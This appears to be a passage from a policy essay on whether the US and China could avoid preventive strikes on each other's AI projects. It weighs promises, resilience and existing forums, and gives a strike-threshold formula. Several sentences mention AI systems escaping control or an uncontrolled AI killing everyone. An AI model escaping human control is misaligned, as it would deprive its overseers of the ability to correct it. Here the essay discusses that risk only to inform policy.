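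A promise is also least reliable when a leader is most afraid. Suppose breaking the promise costs a government *R* in lost trust and angry allies. Leaving aside any competitive benefit, a strike pays when the probability of danger satisfies

*p* > (*F* + *R*) / (*F* + *M*),

where *F* is again the harm of a mistaken strike and *M* the harm that a justified one averts. If *R* equals *F* and *M* is ten times *F*, the promise raises the threshold from 9 to 18 percent. But if a frightened leader thinks *M* is a hundred times *F*, it raises the threshold only from 1 to 2 percent.

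Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not remove the fear. He sees them as a foundation for other measures, and relies mainly on resilience to make a rival's breakthrough less frightening. Resilience lowers *M* in the formula. If *M* fell from a hundred times *F* to five times *F*, a government that had made the promise would need a probability above 33 percent. Mazarr also expects gradual progress, which would make moments of extreme fear rare, though he allows that one sudden breakthrough could change this.

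Frelinger and Mueller offer a version that relies less on promises, called AGI Rideout. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It would neither slow AI development nor try to win the race. The strategy implies that a country able to survive a rival's success would fear it less and so have less reason to risk trying to stop it. The United States could begin without China's agreement, which is a considerable advantage over a treaty.

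Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses will be enough. Some weapons, such as engineered diseases, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenses would eventually work, attackers may get better AI tools before anyone has secured the hospitals and power grids. Resilience also does less to reassure a leader who fears that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. *M* then remains enormous, and neither a promise nor a stronger data center raises the threshold much. The case for renouncing strikes is therefore stronger when the main fear is a monopoly that a well-defended country could withstand.

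Secret sabotage is also a problem for promises, because a laboratory may be unable to tell an attack from a software bug. The two sides would need a way to investigate complaints even if they did not plan to punish anyone.

### What existing forums could do

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, along with the channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has described the dialogue as a body that would inspect laboratories or rule on whether a project was dangerous. The two governments could still use it to explain their red lines, which deterrence requires, or to discuss a promise not to strike.

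Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the two countries can start with narrow cooperation on safety without trusting each other, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through shared software and other countries. Reports about such incidents could also provide evidence of how easily AIs escape control, although a government might withhold a report that made its own laboratories look dangerous.

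The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on AI's risks, benefits and effects. Their annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and their mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel could assess, for example, whether computing power is still a good guide to capability, but it could not inspect a suspected recursion or authorize anyone to stop it. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, so it may not accept the panel's conclusions as neutral.

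China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation, help developing countries benefit from AI and bring national rules and standards closer together. The proposal did not give the organization power to judge frontier projects, though common definitions would help any later inspectors. American officials would probably be wary of a body based in China, as Chinese officials would distrust a coalition of democracies.

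MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty starts with steps that the US-China dialogue could take up. Scher and colleagues suggest secure communication channels, followed by confidential annual disclosures about the most important AI systems and advance notice of major training runs. A government could give such notice without accepting a halt or admitting foreign inspectors. In the first section's example, a notice in the spring might have explained why the data center's power use was about to double, but the intelligence service would still have had to decide whether to believe it.
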